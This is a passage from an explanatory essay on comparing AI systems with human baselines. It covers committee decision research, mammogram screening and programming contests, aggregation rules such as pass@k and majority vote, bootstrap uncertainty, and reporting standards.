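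Survival exercises are even harder to settle by argument. In the best known, set after a crash on the moon, people rank 15 items by importance for survival and are scored on how close they come to an expert ranking. Meslec (2014), in *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, had 333 students do this alone and then in groups of about four. Groups prompted by an analogy to look for their best member beat that member by about 3 points on average. In two comparison conditions, groups scored 1 to 2.5 points below their best member. The results varied widely within each condition, but they suggest that groups lose some of their potential by not identifying who knows most.

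Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that when groups worked on numerical estimates, members' own estimates became much more accurate as they interacted. After accounting for this improvement, they found that the group's joint judgment was no better than the average of its members' estimates. A nominal group formed from estimates made before the discussion would not include the improvement, and so would understate what a real group can do.

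In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences follow from the task. They recruited 1,231 people to do 20 tasks at three levels of complexity, alone or in groups of three or six, giving 180 combinations. Depending on the combination, group performance ranged from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual's. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* reports that groups did very well at making words from letters but struggled to write and choose a product slogan. Both tasks are creative, but anyone can check whether a word is valid, while a group can argue about slogans indefinitely. The effect of group size also depended on the task.

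Because the range is so wide, a researcher who can't test a committee directly should at least look for experiments on a task with similar demonstrability.

Committees of AI agents have the same difficulty. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of agents the moon exercise and two other tasks from research on human groups. The teams matched or beat their average member, but not their best one. In a version where different agents had useful information about different items, the shortfall remained even when the researchers told the team which agent knew about which item. An AI developer therefore can't assume that a team of agents will score as high as its strongest member, let alone reach its pass@k.

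### Two readers of a mammogram

Breast screening is one of the few fields where human committees with a known makeup routinely make the decisions. In Britain, two specialists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree, a third opinion or a discussion settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. Two measures of the readers' accuracy are sensitivity, the share of cancers they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy women they don't recall.

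Suppose two readers each catch 75% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. The pair's performance then depends on how they settle disagreements.

| Rule | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 75% | 5% |
| Recall if either reader is concerned | 94% | 10% |
| Recall only if both are concerned | 56% | 0.3% |
| A perfect arbiter settles disagreements | 94% | 0.3% |

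If either reader's concern is enough to recall a woman, the pair is correct on a cancer when at least one reader is right (any-of-two), but correct on a healthy woman only when both are right (at-least-two). Reporting an any-of-k score for cancers alone would be misleading, since a panel could reach 100% by recalling everybody. Real discussions fall short of the perfect arbiter because a mammogram has low demonstrability at the time of the decision, when the later tests that can show who was right haven't been done.

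McKinney and colleagues compared a Google AI system with three human baselines in *International Evaluation of an AI System for Breast Cancer Screening* (2020). They used past mammograms of 25,856 British women and the decisions the readers had made at the time.

| Human baseline | Result for the AI system |
|---|---|
| First reader | Sensitivity 2.7 points higher, specificity 1.2 points higher |
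| Second reader | Not inferior on either measure |
| Consensus of the readers | Not inferior on either measure |

"Not inferior" means that the study could rule out a shortfall of more than five points, a margin fixed in advance. So the same system was better than one reader and roughly level with the committee. The second reader was already part of a committee, because second readers in Britain can see the first reader's opinion.

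The reference standard also favours the consensus somewhat. Women whom the readers recalled had further tests straight away, which could confirm a cancer. If only the AI system flagged a woman, nobody followed up, and the flag counted as correct only if a cancer was found later. McKinney and colleagues reduced this problem by including cancers found in the following years.

A Swedish study avoided this problem by acting on the AI system's flags. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If at least one of the three flagged a woman's mammogram, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. The researchers then worked out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

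| Readers before the discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI system | 269 |

The AI system alone did about as well as two radiologists, although people still made the final decision in every row. It was more useful as a member of the committee, where replacing a radiologist with the AI system raised the number of cancers found by 11. This fits the earlier evidence that combining people and models helps more when they miss different cases.

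The most recent results come from the MASAI trial, which Kristina Lång and colleagues ran in Sweden with about 106,000 women. Half had standard reading by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system estimated cancer risk, sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. In 2025 the researchers reported that reading with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In 2026 they reported on cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

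MASAI provides much stronger evidence than the 2020 comparison on whether AI improves screening, because it assigned women at random and measured what happened to them. But it can't show that AI beats radiologists, because both sides of the trial were committees that included radiologists, and one also had an AI member.

### Three programmers and one computer

The International Collegiate Programming Contest scores teams rather than individuals. At its World Finals in September 2025, 139 university teams of three, each with one computer, had five hours to solve 12 problems. The contest ranks teams by the number of problems solved and then by time, adding 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves. OpenAI and Google ran AI systems on the same problems under the organisers' supervision, outside the official ranking.

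| Who solved the problem | Problems solved, of 12 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system | 12 |
| Best team (St. Petersburg State University) | 11 |
| At least one of the 139 teams | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 |

The two human rows are equal because the winners solved every problem except one, which no other team solved either. OpenAI's system therefore beat the human teams even when a problem counts as solved if any team solved it. Google's system would have come second, ahead of 138 teams and one problem behind both the winners and the whole field combined. It solved the problem that no team solved, but missed two that the winners solved.

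Programming contests suit committees because an automatic judge runs each program and reports whether it is correct. A member with a working solution doesn't need to persuade anyone, so almost by definition, a team can solve any problem that one member can solve. AI systems benefit from the same feedback. OpenAI's system got 11 problems right with its first submission and the hardest with its ninth. Counting only first submissions would lower its score to 11, but applying that rule only to the AI system would be unfair, since the human teams could also resubmit.

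Sharing a single computer creates a process loss by design. Three people can think about three problems at once, but the team has only 25 minutes at the keyboard per problem. Three programmers working alone, each with a computer, might solve more problems, or they might miss the ones that need discussion. This question can't be answered from the results, because nobody competed alone. The same is true of the FrontierMath competition.

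The AI side was also closer to a committee than to an individual. Google described several agents that proposed solutions, ran them and improved them based on each other's attempts. OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model to write solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. These results therefore compare organised groups on both sides. The human teams had a strict limit on their equipment, while the AI systems had no similar limit on computing power. A comparison between one programmer and one model run could come out differently.

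## Dominance, confidence and conformity in committees

A committee can submit a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. The group may adopt the first suggestion it hears, follow its most forceful or most confident member, or never learn what only one person knows. A member who was right may also give in to the others. Committees of equally able people can therefore produce different human baselines, depending on who is grouped together and how they run the discussion.

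### The first answer and the dominant member

In 2009 the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff published an experiment on how people gain influence in groups. Groups of four students solved mathematics problems from the GMAT, a business school admission test, according to Safari Books Online's *People are Swayed by a Dominant Personality*. PsyBlog reports that each group competed with another and that the researchers studied videotapes of the sessions. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed.

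The groups may have decided well despite that figure, since the first answer may usually have been right and people who solve a problem quickly have good reason to speak first. The bigger concern is who proposed the answers. Anderson and Kilduff had measured members' trait dominance, the tendency to be assertive and take charge. In Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson says that the most dominant quarter of members gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two quarters were equally competent.

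Other members took this assertiveness for skill. According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, they rated the people who spoke most as the smartest, even when those people had offered more wrong answers than quieter members. The leaders' scores on the SAT, a college admission test, were no higher than anyone else's. Similarly, Anderson and Brion's *Overconfidence and the attainment of status in groups* found that people who overrated their own ability gained status because others wrongly saw them as more competent.

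If dominance is unrelated to skill and a group always adopts the first proposal, the committee's score is just the mean individual score, however many people take part.

A dominant speaker may have more influence in larger committees. *Group discussion as interactive dialogue or as serial monologue* (2000) found that the people a member talked with had the most influence on them in groups of five, while the dominant speaker had the most influence in groups of ten.

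### Confidence in place of accuracy

Following the most confident member is a sensible rule if confidence tracks accuracy. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested this with pairs of people in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010). Both members saw two very brief displays of striped patches, and one display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first decided alone which display it was. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

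The researchers measured sensitivity, s, by how sharply a person's choices changed as the difference in contrast grew. They compared four models of what the partners might tell each other.

| What the pair does | Predicted sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin when members disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 |
| Learns who is better and follows that person | The larger of s₁ and s₂ |
| Weighs answers by confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 |
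| Shares everything each person saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

In the confidence model, each person reports the strength of what they saw relative to their own noise. Adding the two reports gives a signal proportional to s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two members' sensitivities. Because their noise is independent, the sum has only √2 times the noise of one report. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker member is at least √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive as the stronger one.

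Suppose the better member is right 84% of the time on a given display. The confidence model predicts the following results with different partners.

| Partner's accuracy alone | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 84% | 92% |
| 62% | 82% |
| 50% (guessing) | 76% |

The equal pair scores higher than either member but below the any-of-two score, which would be 97% if their errors were independent. When one member guesses, the pair does worse than the better member would alone, because the guesser's noise is sometimes mistaken for confidence.

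The experiments fitted this model best. Fifteen pairs whose members had similar sensitivity outperformed their better members. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly made the task harder for one partner on some trials. The advantage disappeared, and most pairs in which one member was less than about 40% as sensitive as the other did worse than the better member. Pairs needed to talk to gain the advantage. Fourteen pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Eleven other pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still outperformed their better members.

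Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced the gain without conversation. He had 38 people do the same kind of task alone and rate their confidence, matched them into 19 pairs by accuracy, and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident person's answer from groups of three raised accuracy to 71.9%.

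The method backfires when most people are wrong. Koriat reanalysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Some items were misleading enough that most people chose the wrong answer.

| Whose answer counts | Items most people get right | Items most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |

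On the misleading items, choosing the less confident member's answer would have been right 31.9% of the time. Koriat argues that this happens because confidence follows how common an answer is, not whether it is right. For example, someone who says Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more confident than someone who says Canberra. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), he calls the result amplification. A group led by its most confident members becomes more accurate where the majority is right and less accurate where it is wrong, much as it would with a majority vote.

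In the table, following the more confident member scores 3.4 points higher than following the better member on ordinary items and 6.7 points lower on misleading ones. Over a whole test, it therefore does worse if more than about a third of the items are misleading. A test full of trick questions could easily exceed that share.

### Equal say for unequal members

A committee whose members differ in skill should give its better members more weight. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that people give everyone nearly equal weight. They studied 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China, who worked in pairs on a similar visual task with 256 trials per pair. Each man gave an answer and a confidence rating, and when the two disagreed, the researchers picked one of them at random to make the final decision.

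*Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that when two partners disagreed, the more skilled one was right about 70% of the time. But when he had the final decision, he adopted his partner's answer more than 40% of the time. The less skilled partner adopted the more skilled partner's answer only about half the time.

The article treats 30% as the right rate for the skilled partner to give way, but this works only if he can tell when he is wrong. If he can't, he should never give way, and the pair will be right in 70% of disagreements. If he gives way on a random 40%, he is right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%. The less skilled partner, choosing at random between the two answers, is right half the time. Their average is 52%. The real pairs could use confidence to judge when to give way, so they probably did better.

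The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each was doing, widened the gap in skill by secretly making the task harder for the weaker partner, or paid for correct decisions. The review *Making better decisions in groups* notes that members of small groups also tend to match each other's stated confidence. This further hides differences in ability.

Dominance can correct the bias if the more reliable person dominates. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, the researchers again covertly made the task harder for one partner. The pair gave the less reliable person too much credit when the partners judged independently. When they could influence each other as they worked, the more reliable person led the joint decisions and the pair did better. A forceful member therefore doesn't always make a group's decisions worse, and researchers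 can tell whether one does only by comparing that member's influence with that member's accuracy.

### Facts that only one member knows

Sometimes no member of a group has the right answer at first, but together the members have all the facts they need to find it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, and B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four negative attributes.

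In one condition, every student read the full profiles. In the others, each student read about all four of A's negative attributes but only two of its eight positive ones, with a different two for each student. These partial descriptions made B, or in some cases C, look better than A. A group could still have reconstructed the full profiles by pooling what its members knew.

| | Everyone knew everything | Information was split up |
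|---|---|---|
| Students who privately preferred A before discussion | 67% | 23% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 18% of 38 |

Discussion didn't overcome the uneven distribution of information. Afterwards, students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already known, and support for A had fallen slightly. Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than one that only one person knows, and people tend to mention facts that support their current choice.

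The private preferences allow a comparison between these groups and the standard aggregation rules. If 23% of students prefer A, a random group of four has a 65% chance of including at least one supporter of A and a 23% chance of including at least two. The groups chose A 18% of the time, close to the chance of including at least two supporters, and all seven groups that chose A started with at least two. But with full information, 83% of groups chose A, so a committee that had shared its facts could have done much better than the any-of-four score of 65%.

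Stasser and Titus based A's superiority on students' ratings of which attributes were desirable, and they don't claim that A was the correct choice. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, used a question with a right answer. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again spent more time on facts that all their members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

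Whether group members know each other also affects how well they decide. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each important clue was known to only one person. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that a discussion procedure built on advocacy brought out more shared and unshared information, though hearing more facts doesn't guarantee a better decision.

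On an ordinary test, all members read the same question, so any unshared information comes from what they already knew. For example, a team's only number theorist may never mention a useful theorem if the others have already settled on a different approach.

### Giving up a right answer

The best-known evidence that people abandon correct answers under group pressure comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Participants said which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. They accepted the wrong answer on about 37% of trials, whereas people working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When one of the actors gave the right answer, participants accepted the wrong one only about a quarter as often. Real committees rarely contain a unanimous majority that is obviously wrong, so the 37% doesn't estimate how often committee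 members give in.

People may also change their answers without pressure, because they learn what others think. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. They sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk.

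Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates converge but didn't significantly reduce the group's error. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's range, while the students became more confident. Someone who consulted such a group would find close agreement and high confidence without greater accuracy.

But the individual students probably did improve. For squared errors, the following always holds:

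average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170. Their average guess is 110, which has a squared error of 100, while the individual squared errors average 2,167. If each person moves halfway towards the group's average, the guesses become 85, 105 and 140. The average guess is still 110, but the individual squared errors average 617. Social influence can therefore improve the average individual score without changing the group's score, and a baseline of individual answers collected after discussion would overstate how accurate the typical person is alone.

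The choice of average affected the results on these questions more than social influence did. The first guesses about murders had an arithmetic mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, while the true number was 198. A few very high guesses pulled up the arithmetic mean, which is why Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error with the geometric mean.

This choice also complicates their main result. They showed the students the ordinary average, which was usually too high, while the geometric mean was slightly too low on every question. Following the feedback raised the estimates towards the truth, and the group's error fell slightly. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) challenges their conclusion and cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which estimates were more accurate with feedback, whether statistics or arguments, than without it. Whether feedback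 helps probably depends on the questions and on what people see.

### When discussion works

Sharing reasons can work better than sharing numbers. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups follow good arguments or confident people, using problems whose answers people can prove to each other. In the first two experiments, participants working alone read arguments against their own answers, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Many switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. In later experiments, people solved problems alone and then in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many of the others could then solve new problems of the same type alone, so they had understood the argument and hadn't merely given in.

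This seems to conflict with Anderson and Kilduff's results, since a solution to a GMAT problem is also easy to prove. Perhaps the results differ because people in Trouche's groups had already worked on the problem alone, so each had an answer to compare with the first proposal. A group that starts talking straight away may accept the first proposal before anyone has found a better one. The competition with another group may also have encouraged speed.

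Discussion can also improve numerical estimates. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. Unlike in the study by Lorenz and colleagues, people could explain their estimates, and the groups didn't influence each other, so one group's mistake couldn't spread to the rest. A baseline made from several small, separate committees can therefore be more accurate than one made from a single committee or from a much larger crowd without discussion.

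### Equal speaking turns

Many people conclude from such findings that everybody in a committee should speak about equally. The main evidence is a 2010 study in which Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called this general ability collective intelligence. It was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes.

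Later studies disputed this. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and found weak support for a single general ability. Bates and Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies, in which individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups and turn-taking didn't predict performance. Riedl and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, replied in 2021 with a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

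The meta-analysis strengthens the case for collective intelligence more than the case for equal turns, because its measure of how groups worked together covers much more than turn-taking. Almaatouq and colleagues (2023) found that members' social perceptiveness wasn't associated with how much groups talked or how they took turns. This makes it less likely that perceptive members help a group mainly by balancing the conversation.

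Equal speaking time is also different from equal influence. Letting everyone speak can bring out a fact that only one person knows, but giving everyone's judgment the same weight afterwards can lead to the errors that Mahmoodi and colleagues found. A chair could ask each member for an answer and reasons, then let the group follow the strongest argument.

### One right answer among four people

Suppose a committee of four gets this question: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? One member privately gives the right answer, 5 cents, and is 70% sure. The other three answer 10 cents and are each 90% sure.

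| Procedure | Chance that the committee is right |
|---|---|
| Adopt the first answer, with everyone equally likely to speak first | 25% |
| Follow the most confident member | 0% |
| Check every member's answer against the question | 100% |

The four people and their private answers are the same in every row. An AI model that gets this question right half the time would score higher than the first two committees and lower than the third. The 25% could drop further if the correct member is among the least dominant people and the other three are among the most dominant. If we treat Anderson's figures of 36% and 63% as relative chances of speaking first, it would drop to 36/(36 + 3 × 63), or 16%.

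A committee baseline therefore measures how a particular kind of group performs under a particular procedure. To interpret it, readers need to know how the researchers chose the members, whether the members knew each other, how much their skills differed, and how the group settled disagreements.

Researchers also need many committees, because each gives only one result per item. Forty people produce 40 results on an item when working alone, but only ten in committees of four. If the true solve rate is 50% in both cases, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for the individuals and 16 for the committees. Giving one committee hundreds of items measures that committee's performance precisely, but researchers still need other committees because one dominant member may have influenced every answer.

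The most useful addition is to record each member's private answer before discussion, as Bahrami and colleagues and Stasser and Titus did. Suppose at least one of four members privately solves each of 70 items out of 100, and the committee then gets 55 right, including five that nobody had solved alone. Comparing the private and committee answers item by item shows that the committee lost 20 of the original 70 and gained five, while comparing the totals shows only a net loss of 15. The private answers also give the individual mean, majority-vote and any-of-four baselines for the same people without further testing.

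Members' private answers after the discussion also show whether the others overruled or persuaded a member who was right at first. A member who was only overruled will still give the right answer privately.

Recording private answers may itself change the result. It gives quiet members something to contribute and makes it harder for the group to accept the first proposal without thinking, but it may also make people defend answers they would otherwise have dropped. Researchers who want to know how committees normally work could have half the committees skip this step and compare the final scores.

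## How to match the two sides and report the result

With each person's private answers, researchers can calculate several human baselines from the same data. They then have to choose which one to compare with the AI system and how to combine the system's own attempts. These choices are easiest to defend if the researchers write down their claim before anyone takes the test. For example, "This system diagnoses better than a typical doctor" is a claim about one attempt on each side, so the matching comparison is between the doctors' mean individual score and the system's pass@1.

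NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network whose members include the United States, Britain and the EU, likewise tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. A team that has committed to the individual mean therefore can't switch its headline result to a majority vote just because the vote looks better. It can still publish the majority-vote result, as long as it says it chose this rule after seeing the data.

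### Like with like

The grid pairs each human baseline with the AI score that comes closest to it.

| People | AI | What the pair compares |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mean | pass@1 | One typical attempt |
| One person with k tries | pass@k of one model | Repeated tries with a checker |
| Any of k people | Any of k different models | What somebody in a pool can solve |
| Majority vote of k people | Majority vote of k models | Separate answers that someone else counts |
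| Interactive committee | Multi-agent system | An organised group that submits one answer |

The best default is to compare the individual human mean with the AI's pass@1, because this comparison needs no checker and no choice of k. However, the two averages show little about the hardest items either side can solve.

Repeated tries are hard to match between people and models. People remember their earlier tries, and participants in the ARC study also learned whether each one was right. Ordinary pass@k starts every run afresh, so a model may make the same mistake each time. Showing the model its failed answers before the next try would match the human conditions more closely, but developers couldn't reuse old pass@k results.

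When the human baseline uses any-of-k or a vote, the AI side should consist of different models, because repeated runs of one model fail on the same items much more often than different people do. The result then describes a group of AI systems, not any single product. Committees are the most expensive to match because they require many human groups.

A mismatch does little harm if it favours the side that loses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and 24 human experts plan machine learning experiments. Both described experiments to the same AI coding agent, which carried them out. At least two experts worked on each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline, while each model's result was an average over six runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still came out ahead. By the study's measure, the best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing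 time as the model to reach the same score. Using the best expert attempt made the baseline harder to beat, so this choice can't explain the model's lead, though it might have explained a lead for the experts.

### When no counterpart exists

The simulated panel in MAI-DxO has no human counterpart, because the physicians in that study all worked alone. In such cases, researchers can report both the individual mean and the any-of-k score for groups of the same size. A real committee usually scores somewhere between the two. If the AI system scores above both or below both, using a committee probably wouldn't change which side scores higher. If it scores between them, the comparison is unresolved until someone tests a committee.

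A group's score can fall outside these bounds. Groups beat the any-of-k score on the card selection task by combining partial ideas, and a committee that follows its most confident member can do worse than its average member. Reporting two numbers also lets people quote whichever suits them.

*AppSci-Bench* shows both of its human attempts at each task next to the mean of three successful AI builds. On three tasks, the AI system did no better than either person, so the choice of baseline makes no difference there. But the AI mean covers only successful builds, so readers would also need to know how many failed.

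### "Above human level" in three versions

Suppose a developer announces that its model performs "above human level" on a six-item test. Five people each took the test alone, and the developer ran the model five times. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
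| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People gave 15 right answers out of 30, and the model gave 19. The developer's phrase could mean at least three things.

| Precise claim | People | Model | True here? |
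|---|---|---|---|
| On average, one run of the model solves more items than one person | 50% | 63% | Yes |
| At least three of five runs are right on more items than at least three of five people | 50% | 67% | Yes |
| Five runs solve more items between them than five people do | 100% | 67% | No |

Ana solved four items, or 67%, so the model's average run didn't beat the best individual either.

A complete version of the claim about averages would also describe the people and the conditions they worked under, as in "On average, one run of the model solved 63% of these six items, and one person solved 50%. The human figure is based on five adults who worked alone for up to 30 minutes per item without AI tools."

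The claim about five runs uses one model where the grid asks for five, so another model might still solve items 5 and 6.

### The whole curve and the raw answers

The pass@k estimator works for people as well as for runs, so the same table gives a score for every group size up to five.

| k | Any of k people | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 68% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 90% | 67% |
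| 5 | 100% | 67% |

The model leads at k = 1, and people lead from k = 2 onwards. A reader who saw only the top or bottom row would miss the reversal. A curve like this requires at least as many people on every item as the largest k. With five people per item, the point at k = 5 depends on a single group.

Publishing the item-by-person table lets readers apply an aggregation rule that the developer didn't choose. The number of people who solved each item is enough to calculate the individual mean, any-of-k and at-least-two scores. Finding the best individual requires each person's results, and taking a vote requires the actual answers, including the wrong ones.

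Releasing the answers can give away a private test or identify participants. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by replacing each distinct response to an item with its own code, such as "answer 7", so that readers can count votes without learning what the responses were.

### Intervals over people and items

The 50% human score comes from five particular people and six particular items. Other people might have done better or worse, and so might the same people on other items. A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing results:

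1. Draw six items from the original six at random, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw five people and five runs in the same way.
3. Calculate the human score, the model's score and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the invented example, the standard error of the human score depends heavily on what the researchers redraw.

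| What they redraw | Standard error of the human score |
|---|---|
| People only | 5 points |
| Items only | 13 points |
| People and items | 15 points |

Resampling only the people, but not the items, makes the baseline look about three times as precise as it is. The five people had similar total scores, but the number who solved each item ranged from one to five, so most of the uncertainty comes from the items. On a long test with a small panel whose scores vary widely, most of it would come from the people.

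Researchers need to redraw the items if their claim is about items of this kind, but they can keep them fixed if it is only about these six. The same rule applies to people.

People and the model should answer the same sample of items. The model's 13-point lead then has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Drawing items separately for each side would raise the standard error to about 24 points, because one side could get an easy set and the other a hard one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which compares AI models at different reasoning settings, notes that paired tests are more sensitive than checking whether intervals overlap, for the same reason. Its bootstrap also keeps all attempts at a problem together.

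Treating related results as independent evidence makes intervals too narrow. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked language models by comparing research proposals in pairs. The 1,200 pairs came in sets of six that shared the same four proposals and background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, although the ranking stayed the same. Ten answers from one person, or answers from ten members of one committee, are similarly related.

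*TasteVal* computes its intervals by resampling tasks and model runs, but not experts. For the ratio of 2.3, Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each task had an average of three experts, so a different group could easily have produced a different best attempt. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the lower end of the interval is already close to 1, the value at which the model and the best expert would be equal.

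If a study has only one committee, a bootstrap that resamples committees draws the same one every time. It therefore estimates the variation between committees as zero, even though the researchers have no information about it.

Eight teams are better, but they still give a poor estimate of how much teams differ. If team scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to twice the observed one. The number of items also matters. In the FrontierMath competition, the choice of 23 problems alone adds about 11 points of uncertainty on either side of the average team's 19%.

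The bootstrap also tends to underestimate any-of-k scores, because a random draw of five people from five usually repeats someone and leaves someone else out. In the invented example, the redrawn any-of-five scores average 83%, compared with an actual score of 100%. Researchers who want an interval for any-of-five should recruit many more than five people and draw groups of five from them.

A statistical model can separate these sources of uncertainty more directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. A simple version for people would set the log-odds of success equal to the person's skill minus the item's difficulty. It could handle panels in which people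 answered different items, but its results depend on whether one skill level per person and one difficulty level per item describe the data well.

### The conditions on each side

Aggregation is one of several choices that affect a baseline. The table lists other details a reader needs, why each is needed, and what it takes to provide it.

| What to report | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How the developers chose the items, and whether the same people's results affected the choice | Selection can raise or lower the human score | A clean baseline needs new participants |
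| Time allowed and time used | People who ran out of time might have succeeded later | Researchers have to record when people start, pause and stop |
| Tools, including AI assistants | People with AI help aren't a purely human baseline | Rules are hard to enforce when people work at home |
| Practice and preparation | Developers may have tuned the AI system on similar items | Practice items and training time |
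| Pay and bonuses | People may give up early if success earns them nothing | Good incentives make a panel more expensive |
| Cost per attempt on both sides | Readers can compare the two at equal cost | Companies may want to keep prices private |
| Who or what picked the winning attempt | A pass@k score assumes a reliable checker | Someone has to test the checker |

Few developers provide such details. Kang and colleagues found that only one of the 49 image tests with a human baseline had a stated time limit for people.

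A small table can be enough to show how conditions differed between the two sides. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Both received scores from 0 to 100 under the official rules. The paper's table of conditions shows that the contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, while the AI system gave one response per run.

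Differences in preparation are easy to overlook. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and measure the final score on another. An AI system may therefore be tested after many rounds of adjustment on similar items, while people see such items for the first time. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this difference by paying their experts to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

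The checker matters because the best of many noisy results may be partly luck. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best time will seem to improve even if its changes do nothing. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, neither was faster than the starting point. A human contestant's best time would need to be retested in the same way.

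### What the standards ask for

The STREAM reporting standard divides its requirements for human baselines into a minimum and further details for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the developers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary statistic | Its uncertainty, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
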